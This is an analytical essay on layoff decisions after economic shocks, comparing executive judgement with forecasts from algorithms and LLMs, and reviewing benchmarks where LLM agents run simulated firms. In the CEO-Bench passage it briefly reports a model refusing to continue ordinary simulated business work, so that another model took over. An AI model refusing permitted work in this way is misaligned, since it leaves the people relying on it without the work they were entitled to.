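Executives may also judge layoffs by how they themselves benefit. Agarwal and Kolev (2016), in *Strategic Corporate Layoffs*, noticed that large listed US companies often announce layoffs within days of one another, although the average S&P 500 company announces them only once every five years. Private firms of similar size don't cluster their announcements this way.

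Agarwal and Kolev attribute the difference to chief executives' concern for their reputation with investors. A layoff in good times suggests that the firm has a poor manager, so managers put it off. When bad economic news arrives, or a very large company announces cuts, investors are more likely to blame the economy, and the share price falls less. Managers who have been waiting then announce their layoffs at about the same time.

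*Layoff Announcements Come in Clusters* (2017), an article from Kolev's business school, SMU Cox, describes a sample running from 1970 to 2010. After one of the 20 largest firms announced layoffs, other large firms tended to follow, and the effect was twice as strong within the same industry. The firms that followed tended to have few analysts watching them and chief executives who were new to the job or received much of their pay in shares. Kolev says the earlier announcements caused the later ones, and that shared news such as a hurricane or a terrorist attack doesn't explain the pattern.

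This is better evidence about when executives cut jobs than about whether they should. The clusters last from a day to a little over two weeks, which is hardly enough time for a large company to plan a layoff from scratch, so many of the followers probably had one ready. Kolev says he isn't claiming that there are too many layoffs. But on his account, firms that follow others also do most of their cutting in recessions. Executives might then present cuts they already wanted as a response to a shock.

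A more charitable explanation is that executives learn something from a rival's announcement. Bordeman, Kannan and Pinheiro (2018), in *Rival Growth Prospects and Equity Prices*, found that when a layoff was bad news for the company announcing it, rivals' shares fell by an average of 0.60%, and when it was good news they rose by 0.44%. Investors evidently treat a layoff as news about the whole industry, and a sensible executive could do the same. This doesn't explain why private firms don't bunch their layoffs, since their managers read the same news. However, private firms have less reason to announce layoffs publicly.

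Jeffrey Pfeffer, who has studied hiring and firing for four decades, calls layoffs in the technology industry "social contagion" in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why “Copycat” Layoffs Won’t Help Tech Companies*. He says companies are cutting jobs because others are. This is an expert's opinion from an interview, and a fall in demand across the industry would produce much the same pattern.

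The evidence on investment comes from executives' own admissions. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, and 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings. Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* adds that 55% would delay starting a project to avoid missing an earnings target. After a shock, delaying a project can be wise because the firm may soon learn whether its customers will return. But an executive who delays to meet this quarter's target will sometimes hold back a project that should go ahead. The survey dates from late 2003 and recorded only what executives said they would do, though people rarely exaggerate admissions like these.

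An optimiser has no shares or reputation to protect, and a rival's layoffs affect its recommendation only if someone puts them in the data. But executives choose its objective. If they tell it to raise this quarter's earnings, it will recommend the same cuts that an executive worried about investors would make. An LLM's training text includes many companies explaining why they had to lay people off, so the LLM may suggest a cut merely because that is what companies usually do.

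### An event that is new to both

The executive hasn't been through the event before either. She may have managed a firm through 2001 or 2008, but one or two earlier shocks of a different kind are a very small sample, and an LLM has been trained on accounts of both. The LLM's lack of precedents is a reason to trust it less than usual, but not by itself a reason to trust the executive more. She has private information and a better grasp of the firm's goals, but her judgment also suffers from overconfidence, which among finance chiefs was worst in turbulent times, and from any personal interest in how the cut looks to investors.

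But the evidence that formulas beat experts doesn't apply to unprecedented events either. The 136 studies concern human health and behaviour, and most involve making the same kind of prediction many times in conditions that stay much the same. Doctors' patients this year resemble last year's, so a formula's old weights still work. A company decides once how to respond to a pandemic, and it has no earlier pandemics to derive weights from.

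Dawes's finding about equal weights helps a little here, because it suggests that a formula can do well even if its weights are poor. But the formula must still count each fact in the right direction, and an unprecedented event can change that direction. When the borders closed, the hotels that stopped logging in were not lost customers. A formula that kept counting them as lost would make the same mistake with every hotel on the list, so consistency helps only while the rule is roughly right.

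An LLM may lack even the consistency of the formulas in these studies, which always gave the same answer to the same facts. Its advice can change with the wording of the question. Meehl's results therefore support using a planning system in an ordinary year more than using a chatbot in the first month of a pandemic. More direct comparisons include a Cambridge simulation in which both executives and an LLM have run a car company, and field studies of managers who override software at work.

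## The case for dividing the decision between machine and executive

If the machine lacks facts and the executive is too sure of hers, a company may do better to give each of them only part of the decision. The best-known way to divide it comes from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who also wrote *Prediction Machines*, the book Felin and Holweg argue against. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates prediction (estimating how likely each future is) from judgement (working out what an action would be worth in each one).

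### Prediction and judgement

In the optimiser's formula, Σ *p*(*s*) · *V*(*a*, *s*), the machine would supply the probabilities, *p*, and a person would supply the values, *V*. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A machine can estimate the probability of fraud, but the bank also has to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer or paying a thief.

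In the layoff example, the cut gains $42 million in a long slump and loses $27 million in a short one, so it breaks even when a long slump is 39% likely. Suppose the founders would give up $10 million to protect their reputation as an employer. Counting that amount, the cut gains $32 million or loses $37 million, and the break-even probability rises to 54% (37 ÷ 69). The $10 million can't come from a forecast, because it depends on what the founders want.

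In the economists' model, judgement takes time. A person thinking about one possible future has some chance each month of working out what the action would be worth in that future. The delay costs money. A good forecast lets her skip the futures that won't happen, so better prediction usually makes judgement more valuable. The exception is someone who judges so quickly that she would have worked through every future anyway.

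The model suits an ordinary year better than the month after a shock, because it requires a safe action with a known result, and a firm that is losing cash may not have one. Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that the most complex decisions may suit machines better than people, which may surprise those who favour human judgement in a crisis. When a machine can't predict which future is coming, thinking hard about each one may not be worth the effort. The best choice is then a default that does tolerably well on average, and a firm can program that. People would add most in cases that are too rare for a written rule but still predictable.

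The evidence for dividing decisions between machine and executive is thin. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, cite a study in which AI tools raised the productivity of call-centre staff by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. In another study, at a university debating competition, AI made strong debaters 12% more likely to win and hardly helped weak ones. The economists think AI replaced human prediction in the call centre and gave people with good judgement an advantage in the debates. That is plausible, but other explanations would fit the same results, and neither task resembles deciding on layoffs. Their later model in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) allows that some AI tools don't complement judgement at all.

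### Facts that only the executive has

The phone calls in the layoff example don't fit this split neatly. When customers told the head of sales that they had only paused their orders, he learned something about *p*, which was supposed to be the machine's part.

The other main argument for sharing the decision is that the executive may know things the algorithm doesn't. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models a manager who receives an algorithm's recommendation and also has private information that the algorithm can never observe. An executive who has learned something relevant from phone calls, for example, should therefore be able to change the decision. The argument is weaker for any fact the executive could type into the system.

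Avi Goldfarb would say that an executive who knows why hotels have stopped logging in is forecasting too, so the firm has two forecasts to combine. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a host imagined a machine that had learned that people carry umbrellas when it rains, and then encountered protesters in Hong Kong carrying them. The host suggested that noticing the new context takes human judgement. Goldfarb replied that the machine had simply made a bad prediction. He defines judgement as deciding how bad such a mistake would be, and whether to pay for a better forecast or some kind of insurance.

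Goldfarb also accepts that, with enough data, a machine could learn to predict people's judgements. He doubts there will always be enough data, partly because what people want can change. For example, the founders might value their reputation differently after the borders close.

### Weighing two forecasts

Suppose the machine and the executive each forecast next year's sales. Each forecast is the truth plus an error. The errors average zero, so neither forecast is biased, and they are independent of each other. Call the machine's error variance, the average of its squared errors, *M*, and the executive's *E*. If her forecast gets weight *w* and the machine's gets 1 − *w*, the error variance of the combined forecast is

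*w*² · *E* + (1 − *w*)² · *M*

This is smallest when

*w* = *M* / (*M* + *E*)

The executive's weight is therefore the machine's error variance divided by the sum of the machine's and the executive's error variances. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published this rule in 1969, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) restates it for any number of forecasts, then proposes an improvement.

In an ordinary year, the machine's variance might be 1 and the executive's 4, which gives her a weight of 20%. If a shock raises the machine's variance to 9 and leaves hers at 4, her weight should rise to 69% (9 ÷ 13). If the machine forecasts a 30% fall in sales and she forecasts a 10% fall, the combined forecast is a 26% fall with the ordinary weights and about a 16% fall with the new ones.

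The table shows the error variance of the forecast under different weights.

| Executive's weight | Ordinary year (*M* = 1, *E* = 4) | After the shock (*M* = 9, *E* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (machine alone) | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 69% | 2.01 | 2.77 |
| 100% (executive alone) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A firm that keeps its ordinary weights after the shock gets a worse forecast than the executive would have made alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* suggests that people tend to keep a constant weight whether or not they know something useful. The best weight can also differ between questions. An executive may deserve most of the weight on questions about a customer she spoke to yesterday and almost none on questions about one she has never met. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) allows for this by letting the weight vary from case to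 case.

But the 69% depends on the executive's forecasts staying as good as before, and the event is new to her too. If the shock triples her typical error as well as the machine's, her variance rises from 4 to 36 and her weight goes back to 20%. So the formula supports trusting people more after a shock only if the machine's errors have grown by a larger factor than theirs.

A firm can't easily estimate these variances after an unprecedented event, because it relies on past errors and such an event has hardly any. Asking the executive doesn't solve the problem, since the finance chiefs in Ben-David and colleagues' surveys gave ranges that were much too narrow. If she believes her variance is 1 when it is really 4, she will give herself 90% of the weight after the shock instead of 69%.

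Many forecasters avoid the problem by using equal weights. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) gives the usual reasons, including that nobody has to estimate equal weights and that averaging cancels some of the individual errors. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a study that found little to gain from other weights. In the table, equal weights add only 0.45 to the lowest possible variance in the ordinary year and 0.48 after the shock. A firm that gave the executive 20% of the weight when the model had failed would add 3.15, and one that gave the executive 69% when the model still worked would add 1.21. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable choice for an executive who can't tell whether the model still works.

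The formula also assumes that neither forecast is biased. Bates and Granger's method starts by checking for bias and correcting it. After borders close, a model trained on data from when they were open will probably be too optimistic about every hotel, and giving it a smaller weight would reduce that error without removing it.

### Errors from a shared source

Two forecasts are worth combining because their errors partly cancel out. The errors cancel less if the machine and the executive rely on the same news. If both use a bank's gloomy report on travel and the report is wrong, both forecasts will be too low, and averaging them won't help.

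If *c* is the covariance of the two errors, which is their correlation times both standard deviations, the executive's best weight becomes

*w* = (*M* − *c*) / (*M* + *E* − 2*c*)

After the shock, the machine's error variance is 9 and the executive's is 4, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a covariance *c* of 3. Her weight rises to 86%, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 3.86, compared with 2.77 when the errors were independent and 4 if she forecasts alone. At a correlation of two-thirds, her weight reaches 100% and the machine adds nothing. In an ordinary year, she adds nothing at a correlation of only 0.5.

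Shared news can also make her overconfident. Suppose she puts the probability of a long slump at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads a report that is twice as likely to appear before a long slump as before a short one. The odds become 2 to 4, or 33%, so the firm should still keep everyone. She then consults an LLM that was given the same report and now also estimates a higher probability of a long slump. If she counts the LLM's higher estimate as new evidence and doubles the odds again, she gets 50% and dismisses 300 people.

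Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, mathematically analyse what happens when a person double-counts information they share with an AI. If the two share little information, even a weak AI helps. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because double-counting does more harm than the AI's contribution does good, and only a much better AI helps. If they share most of their information, the person should never use the AI as an adviser, and whichever is better should decide alone. Amin and colleagues also conclude that in all three cases the AI should eventually decide alone if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much information executives share with an LLM, but they probably share a lot about a public event such as a pandemic.

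Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured how similar people's prediction errors are to those of two LLMs, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between the errors was 0.22 for the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for questions about future events. The second figure looks doubtful because the paper gives the human forecasters a mean squared error of 0.514, when answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the LLM's errors less like people's. Only one, which asked it to reason as a contrarian, made the correlation negative. It lowered the correlation on the social science experiments to −0.34, and combining the two predictions then reduced the error by about 6% compared with using people's predictions alone. Both models are more than a year old, and nobody seems to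 have run the same comparison on company forecasts after a shock.

### Waiting as a third action

The firm could wait six months and dismiss the 300 people only if the slump persists, instead of deciding now. If the slump ends by then, the result is the same as keeping everyone. If it doesn't, the firm saves 18 months of wages, or $36 million, and pays $6 million in severance, for a net gain of $30 million.

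Regret is the difference between the result of the chosen action and the result of the best action for what happened. In a long slump, for example, cutting now gains $42 million and waiting gains $30 million, so the regret from waiting is $12 million. The table gives the results and the largest regret in $ millions.

| | Six-month slump | Two-year slump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut now | −27 | +42 | 27 |
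| Keep everyone | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Wait, then cut if the slump persists | 0 | +30 | 12 |

If *p* is the probability of a long slump, waiting is worth 30*p* on average and cutting now is worth 69*p* − 27. Waiting is better than cutting now unless *p* is at least 27/39, or about 69%, and it is never worse than keeping everyone. (The executive's weight is also 69%, but the two figures are unrelated.)

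With the option to wait, the firm no longer needs to settle whether the planning system or the head of sales is right. If it can only cut or keep everyone, the 60% from the system's records favours cutting and the 25% suggested by the phone calls favours keeping everyone. Waiting is better at either probability. At 60%, it is worth $18 million, against $14.4 million for cutting now. At 25%, it is worth $7.5 million, against nothing for keeping everyone. Waiting helps most when the original choice is closest. At 39%, where cutting and keeping everyone are worth the same, waiting is worth almost $12 million more than either.

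Waiting is also the choice under minimax regret, the rule of picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule requires no probabilities, which is useful when nobody has a sound basis for them, but this also means that good evidence about probabilities can't change the result. If a long slump were 95% likely, cutting now would be worth about 39 on average and waiting only 28.5, but the rule would still select waiting. The result also depends on which futures are listed, and after an unprecedented event the list may omit the one that happens.

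But a firm should wait only if it can afford to keep paying wages until it learns how long the slump will last. The 300 people cost $2 million a month, so waiting six months costs $12 million, and the firm needs another $6 million for severance if the slump persists. If it has only $10 million for both, it can pay wages for two months and then has to make the cut without knowing how long the slump will last. It ends up with −$31 million in a short slump and +$38 million in a long one, in each case $4 million worse than if it had cut immediately.

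The news must also be clear for waiting to be worthwhile. Suppose that after six months the firm misreads the situation one time in five. It would then sometimes dismiss people just as demand returns, which costs $39 million in severance, rehiring and lost sales, and sometimes keep everyone through a long slump. If the probability of a long slump is 60%, these mistakes reduce the value of waiting to about $11 million, less than the $14.4 million from cutting jobs now. Borders that reopen for some travellers and then close again could easily cause that many mistakes. The example also assumes that nobody resigns while waiting to hear whether they will lose their job.

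### What a system could show

A planning system that gives only one recommendation hides most of this. It could instead show the result of each action in each future, as the table does, along with the probability at which the best action changes. The executive could then apply her own estimate of *p* without changing the model, or question the $18 million for lost sales if it looks wrong.

The system could also describe the fact that would reverse its advice. At 60%, the odds of a long slump are 1.5, and cutting now becomes the best action when they reach 2.25. A fact 1.5 times as likely in a long slump as in a short one would be enough. One such fact might be that large customers have cancelled orders instead of pausing them. News that points to a short slump can't change the advice, so the executive knows to look for signs of a long one, for example by calling those customers.

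*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies algorithms that choose which facts to show a person. It proves that when the designer doesn't know what private information the person has, choosing the facts that would most help someone with no private information gives the best worst-case result. But the proof assumes that the person interprets the facts correctly. A tired finance chief may misread them, and the display with the best worst-case result may not be the best one for her.

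Robust optimisation applies the same caution to the recommendation itself. It chooses an action that does acceptably under every assumption on a list, rather than the best action under a single assumption. Byun and Wilder propose a rule of this kind for deciding whether to invest in a project. The person's choice stands unless the AI's prediction would justify the opposite choice even on a pessimistic view of how good the AI is. On average, the rule never does worse than the person alone, as long as the AI is somewhat informative and its errors aren't too similar to the person's. The more similar the errors are, the more accurate the AI must be, or the less accurate the person, before the rule can change the decision. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of errors, using the AI's prediction helped only when the person's errors were larger than the AI's. After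 a shock that makes the AI less accurate than the executive, the rule would mostly leave the executive's decision unchanged.

### When the system should abstain

A system can also abstain from giving a recommendation when its data look unfamiliar. Recent tests suggest that this possible remedy for distribution shift works least well in the cases where a shock would make it most useful.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, asks when a system becomes more accurate by answering only the cases it is most confident about. This works when the uncertainty comes from missing data, such as a new customer with no history. It works much less well when the world has changed. On film ratings from a later period than the training data, a confidence score based on the number of past observations did no better than abstaining at random, because the many observations described tastes that had since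 changed. Scores that measured disagreement between several models or gave more weight to recent data did better, but didn't fully solve the problem. Doku is the sole author and works at a small company, and his tests cover films, online shopping and hospital patients rather than company finances. But his explanation fits the hotel company well, because a system that relied on the number of past observations would be confident that the hotels no longer logging in had left for a competitor.

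*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested LLM decision models that were supposed to abstain often enough to keep errors below 10% of the cases they answered. On data that differed from the training data, they answered only about 33–60% of cases, depending on the model and the abstention rule, and still exceeded the 10% limit in 3 to 6 of 27 tests. The paper's new monitoring method exceeded it more often than a simpler rule on one model and less often on the other. Both models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might do better. Still, the results show that a certified error limit can fail once conditions change.

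Abstaining also affects whether people keep using the system. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that better advice is useful only if people remain willing to take it. A finance chief who gets no recommendation three weeks in a row might reasonably stop using the system. Most earlier research on reactions to abstention concerned factual questions or safety refusals, not uncertain decisions whose results come much later.

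The firm still has to make a decision when the system abstains. Agarwal and Moehring (2025), who studied fact-checking, found that the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction in those cases added almost nothing. After a shock, however, it is unclear whether the AI's confidence can be trusted. Amin and colleagues add that the method assumes a person's accuracy depends only on the AI's prediction, which usually isn't true when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence.

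Passing the hard cases to a person is not always wise either. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows that always delegating to people can make some decisions worse if those people are biased. An executive who wants to announce layoffs while rivals are doing so may well be biased. As Agrawal and colleagues' model would suggest, a firm could instead agree before any shock on a default, such as waiting as long as cash allows.

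Even without estimating how long the slump will last, the planning system could report that waiting is best below 69%, provided the costs in its table are right.

### An executive team that used AI in its meetings

Most research on sharing decisions with AI comes from theory or controlled tests. *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, 2025) draws on a year spent in the executive meetings of Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with $85 million in revenue. During that year, the company decided to outsource all its production, close its Austrian factory, sell a sewing plant in Slovakia and enter the US market. These decisions resemble those a firm faces after a shock, although Giesswein wasn't responding to one.

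The researchers used ChatGPT before, during and after meetings. Sometimes they just entered the agenda or the executives' questions and passed on the answers, which the executives found obvious or clichéd. They found ChatGPT much more useful when an adviser with experience of strategy, but no special knowledge of the firm, wrote the prompts and followed up on the answers.

The executives valued the interruptions most. They had worked together for decades and could almost finish one another's sentences. ChatGPT was slow and clumsy to use, which made them stop and consider options they might have missed. The tool helped most in the debate about the Austrian factory, which had stood beside the headquarters for more than 50 years. According to Stadler and Reeves, the discussion became more complete and relied more on facts. ChatGPT also quickly estimated the cost of refurbishing the Slovak plant,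 and the estimate was accurate enough for the executives to move on.

This is weak evidence that sharing decisions with AI improves them. It comes from one company, and the researchers judged success by interviewing the two brothers who run it. They didn't report whether closing the factory benefited the company, or what the team would have decided without ChatGPT. The version the team used is also several generations old. Reeves chairs a research institute at Boston Consulting Group, which sells the kind of strategic advice that the article finds AI still needs.

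The team's one clear failure is more informative because it happened in the part of the work people were supposed to do. Before an announcement, ChatGPT listed many things to consider but left out the legal implications. The executives might normally have raised these themselves, but they had come to rely on the lists and didn't notice the gap until later, when they found a solution. Stadler and Reeves call this a "completeness illusion". Executives can add the context a machine lacks only if they keep looking for it, and a long, sensible list gives them less reason to look.

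## How AI-run companies fare in simulations when conditions turn

Researchers can put an AI, an executive or a fixed rule in charge of the same simulated company, give each the same customers and downturn, and compare the results. Nobody can do this with a real company like Giesswein, by rerunning its year without ChatGPT to see whether its executives would have closed the factory anyway. But a simulation's programmers decide how customers, lenders and rivals behave, so an AI may fail because the simulator is unrealistic, or succeed by exploiting a rule that no real market has.

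### Executives, students and GPT-4o in a car company

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an experiment in which 344 people, including students and senior executives from a bank, ran a simulated car company between February and July 2024. The game used real data on car sales, past prices and the wider economy, including the disruption from COVID-19. The researchers also had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading LLM, play the game. A virtual board could dismiss any player.

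In the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, Hamza Mudassir and three colleagues compared GPT-4o with students and bank executives in a business simulation. GPT-4o beat the human players on profit and market share but coped badly with simulated shocks. The board dismissed both GPT-4o and the bank executives sooner than the best students. Mudassir and his colleagues explained that these students had avoided rigid contracts, held little inventory and expanded cautiously, whereas GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit until a shock hit.

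The dismissals mostly measure how exposed each player was when the shock came. They are a much weaker measure of how good the later decisions were, which is what matters to an executive asking an AI about layoffs in the first weeks of a pandemic. The bank executives' poor result fits the surveys in which finance chiefs were overconfident. But bankers have no special experience of making cars, so their result doesn't show that an experienced car executive would have done worse than a student.

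Mudassir also founded Strategize.Inc, the firm that designed the game, and the article predicts that AI systems will supplement or replace strategy consultants. GPT-4o came out before reasoning models, and OpenAI has released several generations since. The game is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that an AI can outperform people in ordinary conditions but be less prepared than they are for a shock.

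### A lender that runs out of cash

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, a simulator in which LLM agents manage a consumer lender's finances for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Each month, the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to check the bank balance, read company records, look up market data or run a cash forecast. It then closes the books to get accurate accounts, asks for new money, or does nothing. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

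An agent has to raise money well before it needs it, because funds arrive one to six months after a successful request. The company receives 70–100% of the amount it asked for. Each successful sale of shares cuts the chance that the next one succeeds by a quarter, so after three sales the chance is 42% of what it would otherwise be in the same market.

In the first version of their paper (March 2026), Han and colleagues tested 11 models and report that 16% of runs survived. The survival rates in their table average 19%. The gap seems to come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the other ten models average exactly 16%. Two finance professionals, with more than 8 and 14 years' experience respectively, also ran the company, and both survived.

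| | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Average score ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 131 | 152.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | 26.1 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 68 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 16.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 50 | 0 |
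| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 43 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 38 | 0 |

The small Qwen model survived in four of five runs, compared with one of five for a model with more than 40 times as many parameters. Han and colleagues stress this difference, but if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five.

The experts' lead is less impressive than it looks, partly because they may have known that bad months were coming. Two professionals with the same years of experience as the experts, and probably the same people, also checked the simulator's financial output over a full run. The score also favours anyone who raises a lot of money. It adds cash in the bank to five times the last year's revenue and subtracts $5,000 for each tool call, but deducts nothing for debt still owed or shares sold. The experts raised $207 million on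 average and ended with $137 million in cash, which makes up most of their score of $152 million. The rest implies annual revenue of only about $3 million.

GPT-5.4 failed by doing nothing, which was its choice 99% of the time across all its runs. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, it began well by reading the accounts and working out that new loans had used up $52 million in a year, so the company would have to slow its lending or raise money soon. Then it ran the forecasting tool on the default settings. The forecast showed cash doubling to about $30 million within a year, and GPT-5.4 dropped the concern.

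GPT-5.4 also relied on outdated figures. In month 58, it described the company's cash position as healthy based on the previous month's balance of $6.3 million, when only about $550,000 was left. The company ran out of money a month later. The agent could have looked up the current balance in one step. The set-up may have contributed to the error, because each month the agent starts a new conversation and sees only its five latest notes unless it searches for older ones.

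In the run described, the large Qwen model failed in a different way. It ran 25 forecasts between months 1 and 17 but never closed the books to check them against accurate accounts. Like the other agent, it waited too long to raise money. It asked for emergency money in month 33, with $261,000 left, and the company failed before any could arrive.

Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened. The experts had a large reserve by then because they had started raising money heavily in the first 20 months. The simulator uses real economic data from January 2015 to December 2025, so months 40 to 60 run from about spring 2018 to the end of 2019, before the pandemic began.

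Han and colleagues replaced the dates with labels such as "Jan 2xx0" so that the models couldn't identify the pandemic and draw on training data about it. This makes the test fairer, but less like a real decision. An agent that reached March 2020 would get data showing a jump in unemployment but no explanation for it, whereas a real finance chief would know about the virus.

The agent also can't cut staff, spending or lending. GPT-5.4 had correctly written that slower lending might save the company, but the simulator had no option for this. The results show how well agents keep track of cash and raise it in time, which matters to any company hoping to wait out a slump, but not whether an agent would cut too much.

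### A start-up that has to spend before it earns

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives agents many more decisions to make, including how much to invest. (Dai and colleagues published a different benchmark called CEO-Bench in the same month, in which a model reallocates capital after four executives give it conflicting advice.) In the Princeton version, Startup CEO-Bench, an agent runs a fictional software company called NovaMind for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end.

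The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and support, and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and simulated social media posts. Customers' tastes drift, rivals improve their products, and the economy goes through a cycle that the agent learns about only from delayed averages.

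Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished above $1 million in their best run: Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million).

The best of three runs is a generous measure, since a real company gets only one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so its average over the three is about $3.8 million. Fable 5's results may be partly the work of Opus 4.8. According to a note on Chen and colleagues' project page in June, Opus 4.8 sometimes took over after refusals in two of Fable 5's runs, and the third stopped because Fable 5 refused to continue.

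Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest example in these studies of an AI that turns to cutting spending. Early in its best run, it settled in its memos on spending less, waiting and protecting cash. It ended with about $71,000, 93% less than it started with. Opus 4.8 explored more widely at first and became passive only after it had built up a reserve, while Fable 5 was still changing its plans near the end.

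This doesn't prove that the cuts caused the loss. A company already in trouble has good reason to cut spending, and Chen and colleagues didn't rerun Opus 4.7's company with the spending restored. But early losses in this simulator are a poor reason to stop investing. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 because the company was paying for development, advertising and capacity. Anyone judging the plan by its cash balance that day might have stopped it. Still, an established firm whose customers have just stopped buying faces a different choice from a company with no customers, which has to spend money to get some.

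All the models did worse than a simple rule-based baseline, which ended with $15.76 million. The baseline keeps its prices fixed and spends almost $7,000 a day on development and advertising, nearly all of it on one group of customers. It adjusts its server capacity and support budget to the number of customers and how much they use the product, and it would stop the optional spending if cash fell to $100,000. It does no market research and ignores the economy.

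The comparison favours the baseline, which Chen and colleagues chose as the best of 24 versions, all tested with the same random seed that the models faced. The baseline was also given the best advertising channel for its customers from the start, while the agents had to find it. Even so, it beat every model without using any information about the economy, apparently just by investing steadily in the right customers. This makes it hard to argue that the models fell behind mainly because they misread the economy.

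The stronger models did show some useful skills. Every week, each agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. During the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which went bankrupt in every run. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also wrote more plans for different futures, such as what they would do if customers left. Chen and colleagues measured this planning crudely, by counting how often the memos used the word "if".

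Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when Chen and colleagues removed the rival from the simulator. They tried this with only one model, so it is unclear whether the stronger models would have gained as much.

Only cash on day 500 counts toward the score, so running the company down can be the right choice in the simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 had lost all of its customers by about halfway through. A real company with the same objective could be left with money but no business.

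The software around a model also makes a large difference. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their makers' coding tools, than in the simple set-up used for the main results. The models took fewer steps per simulated day in those tools, possibly because the tools' instructions are written for software engineering. An agent combines a model with the software around it, so an executive buying one may learn little from a benchmark score for the model alone.

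### Eight companies in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has eight companies run by AI agents compete with one another for the same customers over 500 days, whereas the rival in the start-up simulator is part of the program. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 worth of stock. Every seven days, the agents revise their prices, orders, marketing and development budgets, and can add or remove capacity. An agent can see its own records and its rivals' public prices, but not their accounts.

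The researchers tested eight LLMs and a fixed rule in nine line-ups, each leaving out a different participant. They ran every line-up with three random seeds, which gave 24 results for each participant. The score is the gain or loss in the value of a company's cash and stock.

| | Average score ($ thousands) | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116.9 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98.4 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8.0 | 0% |
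| Fixed rule | −47.3 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.5 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.8 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.3 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.4 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.9 | 37.5% |

Three of the eight models beat the rule. In this hard market, 145 of the 216 companies lost money, though only 16 went bankrupt. When Yan and colleagues repeated the runs for one of the seeds, Astra and Sol averaged a profit every time. Qwen's average switched between profit and loss, so its small gain in the table is not reliable.

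A company's average score depends partly on its rivals, so Yan and colleagues also replaced each model with the rule while keeping the same seven rivals and random seed. Sol earned about $132,000 more than the rule did in its place, Astra $116,000 more and Qwen $23,000 more. DeepSeek V4 Flash earned about $14,000 more, even though its average score is below the rule's. Whether a mid-table model beats the rule therefore depends on how they are compared.

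In the same test, the seven other companies together ended about $350,000 better off competing with Astra than with the rule, and about $221,000 worse off competing with Sol. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that Sol took more customers from its rivals, while Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue, but they haven't tested this explanation.

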